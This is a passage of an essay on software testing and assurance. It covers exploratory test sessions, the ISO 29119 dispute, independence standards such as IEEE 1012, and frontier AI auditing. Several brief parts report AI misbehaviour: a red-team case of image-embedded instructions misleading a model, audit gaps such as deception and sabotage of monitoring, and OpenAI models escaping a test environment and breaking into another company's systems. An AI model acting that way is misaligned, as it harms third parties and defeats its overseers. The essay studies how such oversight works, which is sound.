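| Instruction | Select each zoom level from 1 to 14, wait for the map, compare it with the expected details | Analyse the View menu and report areas of potential risk |
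| Who chooses the next step | The author of the script, in advance | The tester, after each result |
| Likely finds | A level that shows the wrong details | Street names missing after quick zooming; a request for a CD that was already in the drive |
| Likely misses | Faults that appear only when the user zooms quickly | Wrong details at a level the tester passed over |
| Record | Pass or fail for each level | Notes, a list of risks, three bugs and two questions |

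One of the two questions was how he could know which details should appear at which zoom level. Anyone scripting the test would have needed the answer before writing the expected results, so the session had exposed a missing oracle. The third bug was a suspicion that the program became unstable with a slow CD drive or little video memory. Testing that suspicion would be a natural charter for the next session.

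Sessions also give managers something to count. Suppose a team can manage 200 more sessions in the four weeks before release, the product has 25 major areas, and programmers deliver two new versions a week. Then

200 sessions ÷ (25 areas × 8 versions) = 1 session per area per version.

If the manager wants more than that for a risky area, she has to take sessions from another area. Bach's figures showed that over two months his testers spent only about a third of their time testing.

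Careless testing is harder to conceal in this system than in a report that every test passed, mostly because of the debriefings. When the Bachs tried dropping them, the sheets deteriorated and the figures became meaningless. Jonathan Bach also admitted that a "silver-tongued tester" could fool the manager, and that the method was a heavy burden on whoever had to run it. A customer outside the company has only the sheets, and must trust that a competent manager asked hard questions about them.

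### The revolt against ISO 29119

In 2014, James Christie, a tester and former auditor, gave a talk called "Standards: Promoting Quality or Restricting Competition?" at CAST, the conference of the Association for Software Testing. He introduced his audience to an economist's term, *rent-seeking*, which means using rules or political power to obtain wealth without creating any. A group can do this by writing a standard and then selling the training, advice and certificates that people need to follow it. InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard* reported that Christie would have had little objection to 29119 as one more option. He objected because its backers presented it as the responsible, professional way to test, which implied that other ways were neither.

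The talk prompted several listeners to act, and on 19 August 2014 the International Society for Software Testing launched a petition, Stop 29119. The next day the trade magazine Professional Tester answered with *Book burners threaten (old) new testing standard* (2014), which accused the petitioners of opposing all standards so that they could keep depicting testing as a mystic art with themselves as its gurus. The magazine also wrote that the standard's publication might "at last be imminent", though ISO had published the first three parts eleven months earlier.

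Few people on either side seem to have read the standard closely. One tester disliked the closed process so much that he refused to review the standard, and then felt unable to sign a petition against something he had not read (*What is an Appropriate Software Testing Standard?*, 2014). One blogger, however, had read all three published parts and a draft of the fourth (*ISO 29119 Questions*, 2014).

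Stuart Reid, who led the ISO working group, published a reply in September. Andrew Banks, a member of the British panel that shadowed the group, also replied in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections*. They answered some of the objections much better than others.

### Where the replies succeeded and where they failed

ISO's rules require consensus, defined as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition" from any important part of the interests concerned, as Christie quoted it in a comment on a post by James Bach. In *How Not to Standardize Testing (ISO 29119)*, Bach (2014) pointed out that the context-driven testers had two organisations, several conferences a year and a long record of arguing with Reid in public. In his view, the working group had reached agreement by leaving out the people who disagreed.

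Banks answered that the critics should have taken their objections to their national standards bodies. More than twenty countries had taken part in the work, so it was possible to participate, but it was expensive. Michael Bolton, a testing consultant who writes at DevelopSense, noted that members of the international group gave up six days of paid work twice a year and paid their own fares to places such as Seoul, Hyderabad and Wellington. Banks's answer explained how the critics could have objected, but it didn't show that testers agreed with the standards. The group was advertising "the only internationally-recognised and agreed standards for software testing", and the critics were right to object to that wording. But James Bach asked for too much. He wanted all the recognised experts to agree before anyone set a standard, which would give any determined minority a veto.

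Bolton counted 270 pages in the first three parts and feared that the paperwork of proving compliance would take companies' time away from testing. Banks replied that any formal testing needs a specification, test cases and recorded results, but Bolton had already said that he objected only to excessive documentation, so the reply did not address his objection. Bolton's charge, however, rested partly on earlier drafts and on the page count, neither of which shows how much a small project would have to write. A petitioner made a sharper version of the complaint in *Signing the ISO 29119 Petition and the Tester's Manifesto* (2014). He wrote that he would have accepted a standard for testing, but thought that this one and its predecessors were really standards for documents about testing.

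The most detailed quarrel was over the accusation of rent-seeking. Reid wrote that three of his seven editors came from consultancies, one each from a government department, a charity and a university, and that one was semi-retired. On his DevelopSense blog, Bolton checked these affiliations against the group's web pages and the editors' LinkedIn profiles. Five days before Reid's reply, the group's list had shown the editor from the charity as an employee of a company that sold consulting on the standard. Reid had also left himself out of the count, and his own firm offered help with adopting 29119. Bolton concluded that six of the nine core members had ties to consultancies.

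Reid also denied any link between the standard and the ISTQB certificates. He was a past president of ISTQB, and Anne Mette Hass, who edited Part 3, had written that 29119 "is based on the ISTQB syllabi" (reprinted by DevelopSense). His denial was not credible as worded, though he may have meant only that the two organisations had no formal tie.

Bolton had shown that several editors could profit, but not that profit was their motive. The two sides disagreed about whether the editors were creating anything of value. Hass protested that nobody had set out to harm anyone. The petitioners had interests too, since James Bach and Bolton taught a rival approach, and Bach wrote that he wanted "the fair chance to put my competitors out of business".

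Banks also said that the older standards which 29119 replaced had never been mandatory. Christie feared that buyers and lawyers would make 29119 compulsory in practice by writing compliance into contracts. A commenter on Bach's post provided some evidence for this, saying that clients had insisted he comply with standards they had never read. Kaner (2014), in *Please sign the Petition to Stop ISO 29119*, was more worried about courts. If bad software costs people money and they sue a consultant, a judge has to decide what a competent consultant would have advised, and an ISO standard offers a ready answer. Banks replied to concerns about accountability that anyone who signs off a test is already accountable for it, but Kaner's point was that the standard would change how their work is judged. However, Kaner gave no example of a court using a testing standard this way.

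Banks conceded that the standard ought to be cheaper. He wrote that nothing in 29119 prevented other methods, but that a formal testing environment was no place for experiment and unconventional methods. Critics had feared that the standard's supporters believed roughly this.

James Bach argued that those who claim to have a standard for all testers must prove that it deserves to be one, but nobody answered this demand. Bolton said that Reid had admitted having no evidence that the standard worked. In 2013 Reid had listed "No evidence of efficacy" among the things most likely to stop the standard, but the list also included "Fear of change", so he may only have been predicting what critics would say. Banks ended his reply by saying that argument without evidence is unfounded, but he gave no evidence that testers who followed the standard found more faults.

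*A storm about testing* (2014), by the outside analyst Bloor Research, came closest to explaining why the two camps could not agree. It shared the worry that 29119 was too prescriptive, but suggested that the protesters probably needed standards least because they already worked professionally. Skilled testers see a standard as a restriction on their own work, while a customer may be more worried about less skilled testers who took no part in the protest.

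### The standard outlived the protest

ISO did not withdraw anything. According to BSI, its national members reviewed Part 2 and agreed to keep it, though some asked for improvements. Revised versions of Parts 2, 3 and 4 came out in 2021, followed by Part 1 in 2022 and Part 5 in 2024. The series is still growing, and a list from ISO (2026) includes a proposed Part 16, an ontology of software testing.

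In DevelopSense's *Frequently-Asked Questions About the 29119 Controversy*, Bolton explained that the petition was meant to put opposition on record, so that testers would have something to point to if a lawyer or auditor asked about "internationally agreed" standards. It achieved that. He had not expected it to stop 29119. He also predicted that the standard would collapse under its own weight in most places. Razor, a software company, reported that eBay had formally rejected it, but one refusal is little evidence of what the rest of the industry did.

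### AI evaluators with the same doubts

James Bach called testing "not ready for standards" when the trade was more than fifty years old. He judged readiness by whether experts agreed, which they may not do even in an old field. People who make a similar case about AI evaluation usually argue more specifically that nobody yet knows how well most test results predict what a system will do in use.

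Weidinger, Raji and colleagues argued in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) that the usual fixed benchmarks have doubtful validity and that evaluators need to keep refining their measures as they learn. A standard that named particular benchmarks would hinder this and would probably be slow to revise. Eight years passed between the first and second versions of the main parts of 29119, the software testing standard, far longer than a generation of AI models lasts. The British government's decision not to certify methods yet, and Rumman Chowdhury's preference for standards that set only goals, reflect similar doubts.

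The argument from skill has supporters, especially among red-teamers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on the team's work at Microsoft to argue that red-teaming is not benchmarking. A benchmark covers harms that someone has already thought of, and a new capability may bring harms for which no benchmark exists. In one case, a model that accepted pictures and text was easier to mislead with instructions laid over an image than with typed ones. A benchmark of typed requests would have missed this, much as a script that waits for each map to load would miss the fault with quick zooming. The team found that automated tools helped it test more widely, but thought that people had to judge many of the results, particularly in specialised subjects such as medicine.

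Supporters of minimum rules reply that customers cannot wait for the science to mature, because evaluators are already selling their work. "Our experts probed the model and found nothing serious" could describe three weeks of testing by specialists with full access or an afternoon of testing by a beginner, and Shea Brown's clients would have trouble telling which. The more an evaluation's quality depends on the evaluator's skill, the less a customer can learn from the result alone.

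The context-driven school's own example also counts against leaving everything to the evaluator. A company testing a film-recommendation chatbot is much like the makers of the word processor. An evaluator who helps decide whether a powerful model is safe to release is closer to the aeroplane team, for whom Kaner and Bach thought informal practices would be negligent. Taking context seriously would mean stricter records for that evaluator, whatever one thinks of standards in general.

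Standards could require testers to keep records without prescribing their methods. Jonathan Bach's session sheets left each tester free to choose her next test, but showed what she had set out to examine, how long she spent and what she found. An AI evaluator could report the same things, along with the access the developer allowed and the areas nobody had time to test. A dishonest evaluator could still pad such a report, and an honest one would have to keep working attacks out of the public version. Even so, the report could show a customer if an evaluation had lasted only an afternoon.

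## The case for evaluators independent of the developer

A skilled evaluator who keeps honest records may still be checking a model she helped build, for a manager who has promised it to customers by Friday. Supporters of independence think her position matters more than her skill or her records. They give three reasons, which people often treat as one even though each calls for a different remedy.

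### Blind spots, deadlines and distrust

Programmers tend to miss errors in their own programs because the mistake that went into the program also went into their idea of the right answer. Suppose the programmer who wrote the triangle program believed that any three numbers could be the sides of a triangle. Even if he tests it carefully, he may enter 1, 2, 3, which cannot form a triangle, and see nothing wrong when the program returns "scalene", because that is the answer he expects. Myers advised programmers in 1979 not to test their own programs, partly for this reason. A colleague at the next desk may be enough, provided she works out for herself what the program should do.

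Suppose she finds the fault on Thursday and the company has promised the program for Friday. Her manager can decide that nobody will ever enter 1, 2, 3, and leave the fault out of his report. Myers thought that programming organisations should not test their own programs either, because their superiors judge them on dates and costs, which are much easier to measure than reliability. The best-known example comes from hardware. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight. The engineers had already seen the danger, so they needed a way to get their warning past the managers more than they needed someone else to look for problems.

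Customers also cannot tell whether a company's clean report on its own product is honest. They need a verdict from someone outside the company who is free to tell them what he found. An outside expert who reports only to the company may catch problems it would miss, but customers still have no independent verdict.

The phrase "third party" hides these differences. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, chose third-party checks to minimise conflicts of interest, but their definition covers anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. A safety group in the same company could qualify. That group might be very good at catching mistakes, but a sceptical customer would have little more reason to trust its findings than the team's own.

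### Three kinds of independence

Engineers call the checking of a system by a separate group *independent verification and validation*, or IV&V. Later editions of IEEE 1012, a verification and validation standard from 1986, distinguish three kinds of independence.

*Technical independence* means the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem and the proposed solution. They should also use their own test tools, because a fault in a shared tool can hide a fault in the product. If a second version of a tool, such as a large simulator, would cost too much, they may use the developer's, but they have to test it first.

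*Managerial independence* means that the checkers belong to a separate organisation, which chooses what to examine, how and when. They send their findings to the developers and to the managers of the whole programme at the same time, without needing the developers' approval first. *Financial independence* means that somebody outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so nobody can end an awkward investigation by moving the money elsewhere.

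Under IEEE 1012, technical independence addresses blind spots, while managerial and financial independence address deadline pressure. Distrust of the developer gets much less attention. The standard suits a customer, such as a government department, that has ordered a system, can hire the checkers itself and will read what they write. That customer doesn't need a published report, but the public does, because it has no contract with anyone.

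The standard also describes several arrangements that combine the three to different degrees. "Classical" IV&V is strict on all of them. In "internal" IV&V, the developer uses its own staff, preferably people who did not work on the product. In "embedded" IV&V, the weakest form, the developer's own staff work alongside the development team, attend the same reviews and mostly check that everyone follows the agreed procedures.

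### More danger, more distance

Independent checkers are expensive, so safety standards require more independence where a failure could do more harm. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems such as the automatic shutdown of a chemical plant, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). In a system that has to act only occasionally, a SIL 1 function may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and a SIL 4 function no more than one time in ten thousand. The higher the level, the more independent the safety assessor must be of the people who built the system.

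| Level | Minimum independence of the safety assessor | If the design is novel, complex or unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A separate person | The same |
| SIL 2 | A separate person | A separate department |
| SIL 3 | A separate department | A separate organisation |
| SIL 4 | A separate organisation | The same |

The right-hand column would apply to almost any advanced AI model, since its developers cannot fully explain how it works and have never built one quite like it. But even under the strictest row, a large company can use its own assessors as the "separate organisation" if their management and resources are separate from the project's. The table's requirements protect against blind spots and deadline pressure, but they give outsiders no guarantee that the assessor comes from outside the company.

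DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft since 2011, lists objectives for each of five levels and marks some of them as needing independence. At Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, 30 of the 71 objectives need it. The figure is 18 of 69 at Level B, 5 of 62 at Level C and 2 of 26 at Level D. Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has no objectives. For most checks, independence means only that someone other than the author did the checking, so a colleague on the same team qualifies, and a tool may sometimes take that person's place. This weak form of independence is enough because a public authority has to approve the aircraft before it carries passengers, and passengers can rely on the authority where they would not rely on the manufacturer.

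### From missiles to Fairmont, West Virginia

Histories of independent verification and validation (IV&V) usually begin with American missile programmes. In the 1960s the Air Force started hiring one contractor to write the guidance programs for its nuclear missiles and another to check them. In the 1970s it formally required this for software that could affect the arming or launch of a nuclear weapon, calling it nuclear safety cross-check analysis. The Army used independent checkers on its Safeguard anti-missile system in the same period. Nobody could test these systems in the war they were meant for, and a second team of analysts partly made up for that.

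All three kinds of independence were easy to achieve in these programmes. The armed forces held the contracts with both the developers and the checkers, so the developers neither paid the checkers nor set their schedule. The armed forces paid for the checking and, as the customer, needed accurate findings.

NASA adopted the idea later, after the loss of Challenger. The commission that investigated the accident and then the National Research Council recommended independent checks, and in 1993 the agency founded its independent verification and validation (IV&V) facility in Fairmont, West Virginia. It put the facility under its safety office instead of under the managers of any one mission. The analysts there work separately from the engineers building a spacecraft and the managers waiting to launch it, but they still belong to NASA, so their work offers little reassurance to people who distrust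 the agency.

### Auditing an AI company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for independent checks on AI developers. Its authors come from more than two dozen organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate models and would presumably do some of the audits. Under the plan, outside auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security, and to compare their systems and practices with whatever standards apply. The plan covers only "frontier" developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

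There are three reasons for evaluators to be independent of the developer. Outside evaluators guard against groupthink, a company's own safety staff face deadline pressure to sign off early, and the public is right to doubt a company that evaluates its own work. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning, because two of the airliners crashed after the regulator had left too much of the checking to Boeing.

Independent auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can mislead people about everything else the company does. A public chatbot may pass every test while the developer's own researchers use a version without the safety filters. Someone may connect the approved model to a new tool a week after the auditors leave. The public service may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, sit on a poorly guarded server. The auditors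 would therefore examine the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware and what it is used for, and how the company makes decisions. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms from ordinary use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

This goes well beyond traditional IV&V, in which the checkers had one system and usually a specification to check it against. It is closer to a financial audit, except that accountants have agreed rules for what correct books look like.

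Since audits can differ enormously in depth, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an ordinary programming interface, with the model's written reasoning and the option to switch safety filters off; a few internal documents | Abilities that only skilled elicitation brings out; any deliberate concealment |
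| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computer use; safety documents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to all models and to training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision and interview anyone relevant | Elaborate deception, such as sabotage of the monitoring itself |
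| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, checks on the hardware, inspections without warning, several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

At AAL-1 the auditors mostly take the company's word. They might report that in three weeks they found no sign that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, which would be little evidence about the company's other models. At AAL-2 they repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers are using, so they can catch careless work and selective reporting. AAL-3 should expose most deliberate corner-cutting. For example, the auditors could account for the use of the company's computers closely enough to say that it had done no large training run in secret. The last level is meant for readers who assume that the company is trying to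 cheat, and the plan for reaching it borrows from arms treaty verification.

Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought the higher levels might follow in 2027 if someone paid for the research.

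Higher levels also call for more independent auditors. At AAL-1, auditors need to do little more than disclose their conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they should also avoid depending on one client for their income, and staff who move between auditor and developer should wait out a cooling-off period. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the company under audit has to pay the auditors.

In IEC 61508, the danger determines the SIL, which determines how independent the assessor must be. The AALs look similar, but they grade the audit, and Brundage and colleagues largely leave open which systems need which grade. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies, and think it is too early to be more specific. That is reasonable, because nobody can yet quantify a language model's chance of catastrophic failure as a plant engineer can for a shutdown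 valve. But without such a figure, a developer can choose the cheapest audit and accurately describe it as meeting the recommended minimum.

Someone would also have to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would write the standards, with a government giving final approval. It would also accredit auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could check an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. To keep anyone from controlling the body, they want a good share of its board to come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments to share the power to appoint and remove members.

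### Who sets the terms today

In an August report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, listed three purposes for which its members use outside assessors. For *confirmation*, the assessor reviews or repeats the developer's own tests, for instance when a model has scored just below a danger threshold. For *robustness*, the assessor applies its own methods, including attacks on the model's safeguards. For *supplementation*, the assessor provides expertise or extra staff, such as biologists to design a test about pathogens.

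Only robustness work gives assessors much technical independence in IEEE 1012's sense. An assessor doing confirmation works within the developer's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, and one doing supplementation is closer to a temporary member of staff. The Forum's report lists independence of judgement among the marks of a good assessment, but it lets the developer choose when to call in assessors and how deeply to involve them, and it recommends them only "in appropriate contexts".

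In their safety policies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible" (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy at 25 per cent for third-party replication, because the company promised to work with outsiders only if it saw a need and did not promise to let them repeat its tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who evaluate a model uninvited may lose their access to it or face legal threats.

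In a typical evaluation before release, the developer invites an outside group to test a version of the model through a programming interface, for a short time, under a confidential contract that governs what the group may publish. IEEE 1012's three kinds of independence are a fair way to grade such an evaluation.

External evaluation does best on technical independence, though it only narrowly passes. The evaluators did not build the model, and they often bring their own tests. But they see only the model's answers and whatever documents the developer chooses to share, which limits how well they can understand the system for themselves. They may also share too many of the developer's assumptions, and so tend to miss the same things. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that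 the field is small, and that evaluators and developers' staff share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter.

The typical evaluation does not meet the IEEE 1012 standard for managerial independence. The evaluators have their own organisation, but the standard also expects them to decide what to examine and when, and to report without the developer's approval. The developer has a large say in all three.

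An evaluator's grade for financial independence depends on its contract. Some developers pay their evaluators, while other evaluators raise their own money and work by invitation. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the developer controls the terms in both cases. A group that takes no fee still needs to be invited back, and may fear that a harsh report will prevent that. We would need evidence to know whether payment changes what evaluators find, but an arrangement that lets the developer end the work at any time would not satisfy IEEE 1012.

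IEEE 1012 does not address outsiders who distrust the developer. They learn only what the evaluator's contract allows them to be told. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published reports sometimes do not even name the evaluators.

### Evaluators inside the building

In 2026 a few outside evaluators got much closer access to AI developers. In March one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In July and August, after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, staff from METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They spent six days there instead of the planned two. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the access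 at his company would be ongoing.

These are *embedded assessments*, an unfortunate name because "embedded" is the weakest form of IV&V in IEEE 1012. The AI version is stronger because the evaluators belong to outside organisations. They see far more than they could through an interface, which improves their technical independence by letting them draw their own conclusions about how things work. Embedding does less for their managerial independence. At OpenAI, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues also warn that a company that chooses when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects good results.

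Evaluators and developers who share an office for months may grow reluctant to embarrass each other. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between reviews and imposing a cooling-off period before they take a job with a developer they have assessed, as nuclear and banking supervisors do. The American nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and they are there by law, whereas an embedded AI evaluator is there because the company agreed to it.

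Kalkar and colleagues, writing about two months after the September promises, reported that disputes over what evaluators could publish were already threatening the evaluators' independence. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every three months and keep control of the text. The developer could remove sensitive details but not unwelcome findings, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the cuts affected the conclusions.

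### Rules that evaluators wrote for themselves

Some evaluators have tried to settle the terms in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, has a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its first version dates from December 2025. Brundage and colleagues describe its main terms. The evaluator's pay must not depend on the result, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including any financial dependence on the developer. It must also be free to choose its own methods and criteria for success or failure. The standard also covers openness about who did the work, its scope, the limits on access and any constraints on publication. In 2026 the Forum also endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them.

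AEF-1 is strongest on technical independence, where it protects the evaluator's choice of method. Its financial requirements are modest, because the developer can still pay the evaluator a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and can still award the next contract. On access and publication, it relies heavily on disclosure. Disclosure is useful, but a customer who learns that the developer removed a chapter from the report still can't read that chapter.

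IEEE 1012 was enforceable in military programmes because the customer could write it into both the developer's contract and the verifier's. AI evaluators have no such customer. They can commit to following AEF-1, but no developer has to accept its terms. If one group turns down a bad contract, the developer can offer it to another that never adopted the standard.

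## The case for making testing part of development

Separating testers from developers delays feedback. Suppose a programmer leaves a comparison out of the triangle program on Monday and hands the program to a test department that already has a week's work waiting. By the time he hears that 3, 4, 3 gives the wrong answer, he is busy with something else and has to remind himself how the program works. Programmers may also check their own work less carefully when they know somebody else will look for their mistakes.

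People who want testing to be part of development think programmers should write the tests, run them many times a day and take responsibility for the quality of the result. Myers gave almost the opposite advice, partly because programmers have blind spots about their own work. Supporters of integration can accept that and still bet that a large set of quick tests, run within minutes of each change, will prevent more trouble than a separate department that finds faults weeks later.

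### How programmers test as they go

In *test-driven development*, the programmer writes each test before the code that has to pass it. Kent Beck made the method popular as part of Extreme Programming, a way of developing software in very short steps. Testing References dates the first Extreme Programming project, at the car maker Chrysler, to March 1996. For the triangle program, one cycle might go like this:

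1. The programmer writes a few lines of code, called a unit test, that give the program 3, 4, 3 and expect "isosceles".
2. She runs the test and watches it fail, because the program cannot yet compare the first side with the third. If the test passes at this stage, it is either unnecessary or broken.
3. She adds just enough code to make it pass.
4. She tidies the code, reruns all the earlier tests to make sure she has broken nothing, and starts on the next test.

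The programmer has to decide on the right answer before she writes the code, so every test has an oracle, a way to tell whether the output is correct. But the oracle is her own opinion. If she expects "scalene" for sides of 1, 2 and 3, which can't form a triangle, she will write a test that the faulty program passes.

A reader of a Microsoft blog cited a company study in which teams using the method had 60 to 90 per cent fewer defects but took 15 to 35 per cent longer on development. These figures are second-hand, and the fall in defects may be partly due to the kind of teams that were willing to try the method.

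In *continuous integration*, programmers who share a program each make a small change to a copy of the code and send it back at least once a day. A server then builds the whole program with the change included and runs the automated tests. If any test fails, the programmer repairs or withdraws the change before colleagues build on it.

Suppose one programmer changes the triangle program to answer "invalid" to 1, 2, 3, while a colleague writes a drawing program that recognises only the three original labels. Each program passes its own tests. An automated test that runs both together would fail the same afternoon, when there are only a few new lines to search for the cause. Without it, the programmers might not discover the problem until just before release.

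### From recorded clicks to unit tests

Neither method is practical if people have to run the tests by hand, but the first commercial tools were mostly for testers rather than programmers. Testing References lists AutoTester, released in 1985 for MS-DOS, as the first commercial test tool for the PC. Segue Software, which later sold SilkTest, started in 1988. Mercury Interactive followed in 1989 with LoadRunner, which tests how a system performs under heavy use. Mercury released WinRunner in 1995 and QuickTest, originally for testing business software from SAP, in 1999.

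WinRunner was a record-and-playback tool. It recorded a tester's actions as she worked through a program, and could then repeat them on each new version and check the results. Such recordings break easily. If a designer moves a button, the tool may click on an empty part of the screen and report a fault that doesn't exist. Recordings also require a finished screen, so they are little help to a programmer still writing the code behind it.

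Unit tests call the code directly instead of going through the screen. In 1997 Beck and Erich Gamma wrote JUnit, a free framework for unit tests in Java, and programmers soon copied it for other languages. In 2001 staff at the consultancy Thoughtworks wrote CruiseControl, an early continuous integration server. In Microsoft's *Changes in Test*, one developer connected the company's layoff of 62 testers with the spread of unit testing. He wrote that within about five years it had gone from something programmers talked about to something everybody did, but he admitted that he didn't know the details of the layoff.

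At Google, engineers who specialised in test tools built the frameworks that made automated testing possible. According to Google (2016), manual testing then shrank to checks on new features, usually where several products connected. The company still had testers, but they spent more of their time writing scripts and tools and advising product teams on automation.

### How Microsoft merged its testers and developers

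Microsoft had about 9,000 testers in 2008, and as many developers, according to Microsoft Press (2008). Many of the testers were engineers who wrote test code but seldom worked on the products themselves. On a Microsoft blog, a test specialist defended having nearly one tester per developer as a sign of how much the company valued testing. Google had far fewer testers per developer.

In *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, Gergely, an engineer who worked under this system, described a 2012 Skype team of twelve developers and six test engineers. A developer would finish a feature and hand it over, and the next day a test engineer would return it with a fault. The developer would fix it a few days later, and the test engineer would find another. Some developers thought the test engineers should write even the unit tests. Some also looked down on the test engineers, who knew they would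 have better prospects as developers. The test engineers struggled for months to build a system for automated tests. When the developers joined in, it was running within two weeks.

Early in 2014 Gergely moved to a Skype team that released a new version every day. Its managers quietly let the three test engineers write product code and made the six developers test their own work. The waiting ended, and so did the arguments over whether a fault was worth fixing. Gergely, a developer, preferred the new arrangement but still thought testing skill was needed. When he worked with a test engineer, he concentrated on making a feature work, and the engineer pointed out cases he had missed.

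Microsoft retired the separate role in the middle of that year. Its search engine, Bing, had already moved automated testing to developers and kept quality assurance staff to try the product as ordinary users would. In July, as Geier (2014), in *CEO Nadella says he will shake up Microsoft's culture*, reported, chief executive Satya Nadella told employees that the company would "streamline the engineering process". He also said that for cloud software it made more sense for developers to test and fix bugs than to have a separate team do it, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in Scrum Inc.'s *Agile Means Get Rid of Test Teams!*

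A week after Nadella's message, Microsoft announced 18,000 job cuts, about 14 per cent of its workforce (Kell, 2014). Fortune's *Microsoft seen planning biggest round of job cuts in five years* (2014) had passed on a report that testers might be among those affected. Most of the cuts fell on the Nokia phone business, but Gergely wrote that many test engineers also lost their jobs. Because Microsoft merged testing and development at about the same time as it cut jobs, it is hard to tell how far it acted to improve its software and how far to save money.

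Three years later, Brian Harry, who ran Microsoft's online service for software developers, gave the fullest explanation in *How we approach testing VSTS to enable continuous delivery* (2017). He wrote that his testers had built up tens of thousands of tests over eight years. Running them all took most of a day, and sorting out the false alarms took many more hours. When developers changed the product on purpose, repairing the tests could take weeks. Harry also complained that developers were not accountable for quality and had little reason to write code that was easy to test. In about 2015 his group merged the developer and tester roles and began replacing the old tests with new ones at four levels.

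| Level | What the test needs | When the team ran it in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Only the code under test | With every proposed change |
| L1 | The code and a database | With every proposed change |
| L2 | A full installation, with stand-ins for parts such as logging in | Repeatedly throughout the day |
| L3 | The live service | No regular schedule yet |

On a typical working day the team carried out

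450 runs × 45,300 tests ≈ 20 million tests.

With so many tests, even a few unreliable ones are a problem. A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, and programmers who see too many of them start to ignore failures. Harry's team kept rerunning its L2 tests on versions that had already passed. If a test failed on a rerun, the system switched it off until someone had dealt with the cause, which took under four days on average. A few of these failures came from real timing faults in the product.

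Harry called the change "a massive investment" and wrote that quality, speed and engineers' satisfaction were starting to improve, but he gave no defect counts. Scrum Inc., a consultancy, claimed in 2014 that bugs in Microsoft's development tools had fallen by 90 per cent because the company had got rid of test teams. But Harry's service was one of those tools and, by his account, still had separate testers until about 2015, so removing test teams cannot fully explain the fall.

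Business Insider's *One of Satya Nadella's key changes at Microsoft could be backfiring* relayed criticism that Microsoft's products felt unfinished, mainly because the company had made the change too fast. In Microsoft's *Don't Call My Baby Ugly*, a manager in the company's IT department anticipated this kind of worry. She told engineers in the merged role to "test your own code!" To catch the faults they missed, they would use *flighting*, in which "the customers are testing your feature for you". The engineers would release a feature to their own team, then to some volunteers, and finally to everyone, and would switch it off if too many faults appeared.

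Flighting makes sense for a website, where engineers can withdraw a bad feature quickly, with little loss to customers. Gergely thought the merger suited teams that release every day, but that Windows needed a different approach to quality.

### Whether the job shrank, changed or moved

American employers had 190,120 testers in May 2021 and 203,040 in May 2023, an increase of 7 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* reports for those months. If most employers had followed Microsoft, testers should have become scarce. But in a separate Bureau series, *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, the number fell by 7 per cent, from 201,700 in 2024 to 187,600 in the next edition, for 2025. The number of developers rose slightly over the same year, to about nine for every tester.

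The Bureau also lowered its forecast for growth in the number of testers over a decade from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, which would still leave fewer testers in 2035 than in 2024. However, a fall in one year is weak evidence of a trend, and the Bureau gave testers their own category only in 2018, too late to record what happened at Microsoft. An engineer who lost the title of tester in 2014 but went on writing tests would probably now count as a developer.

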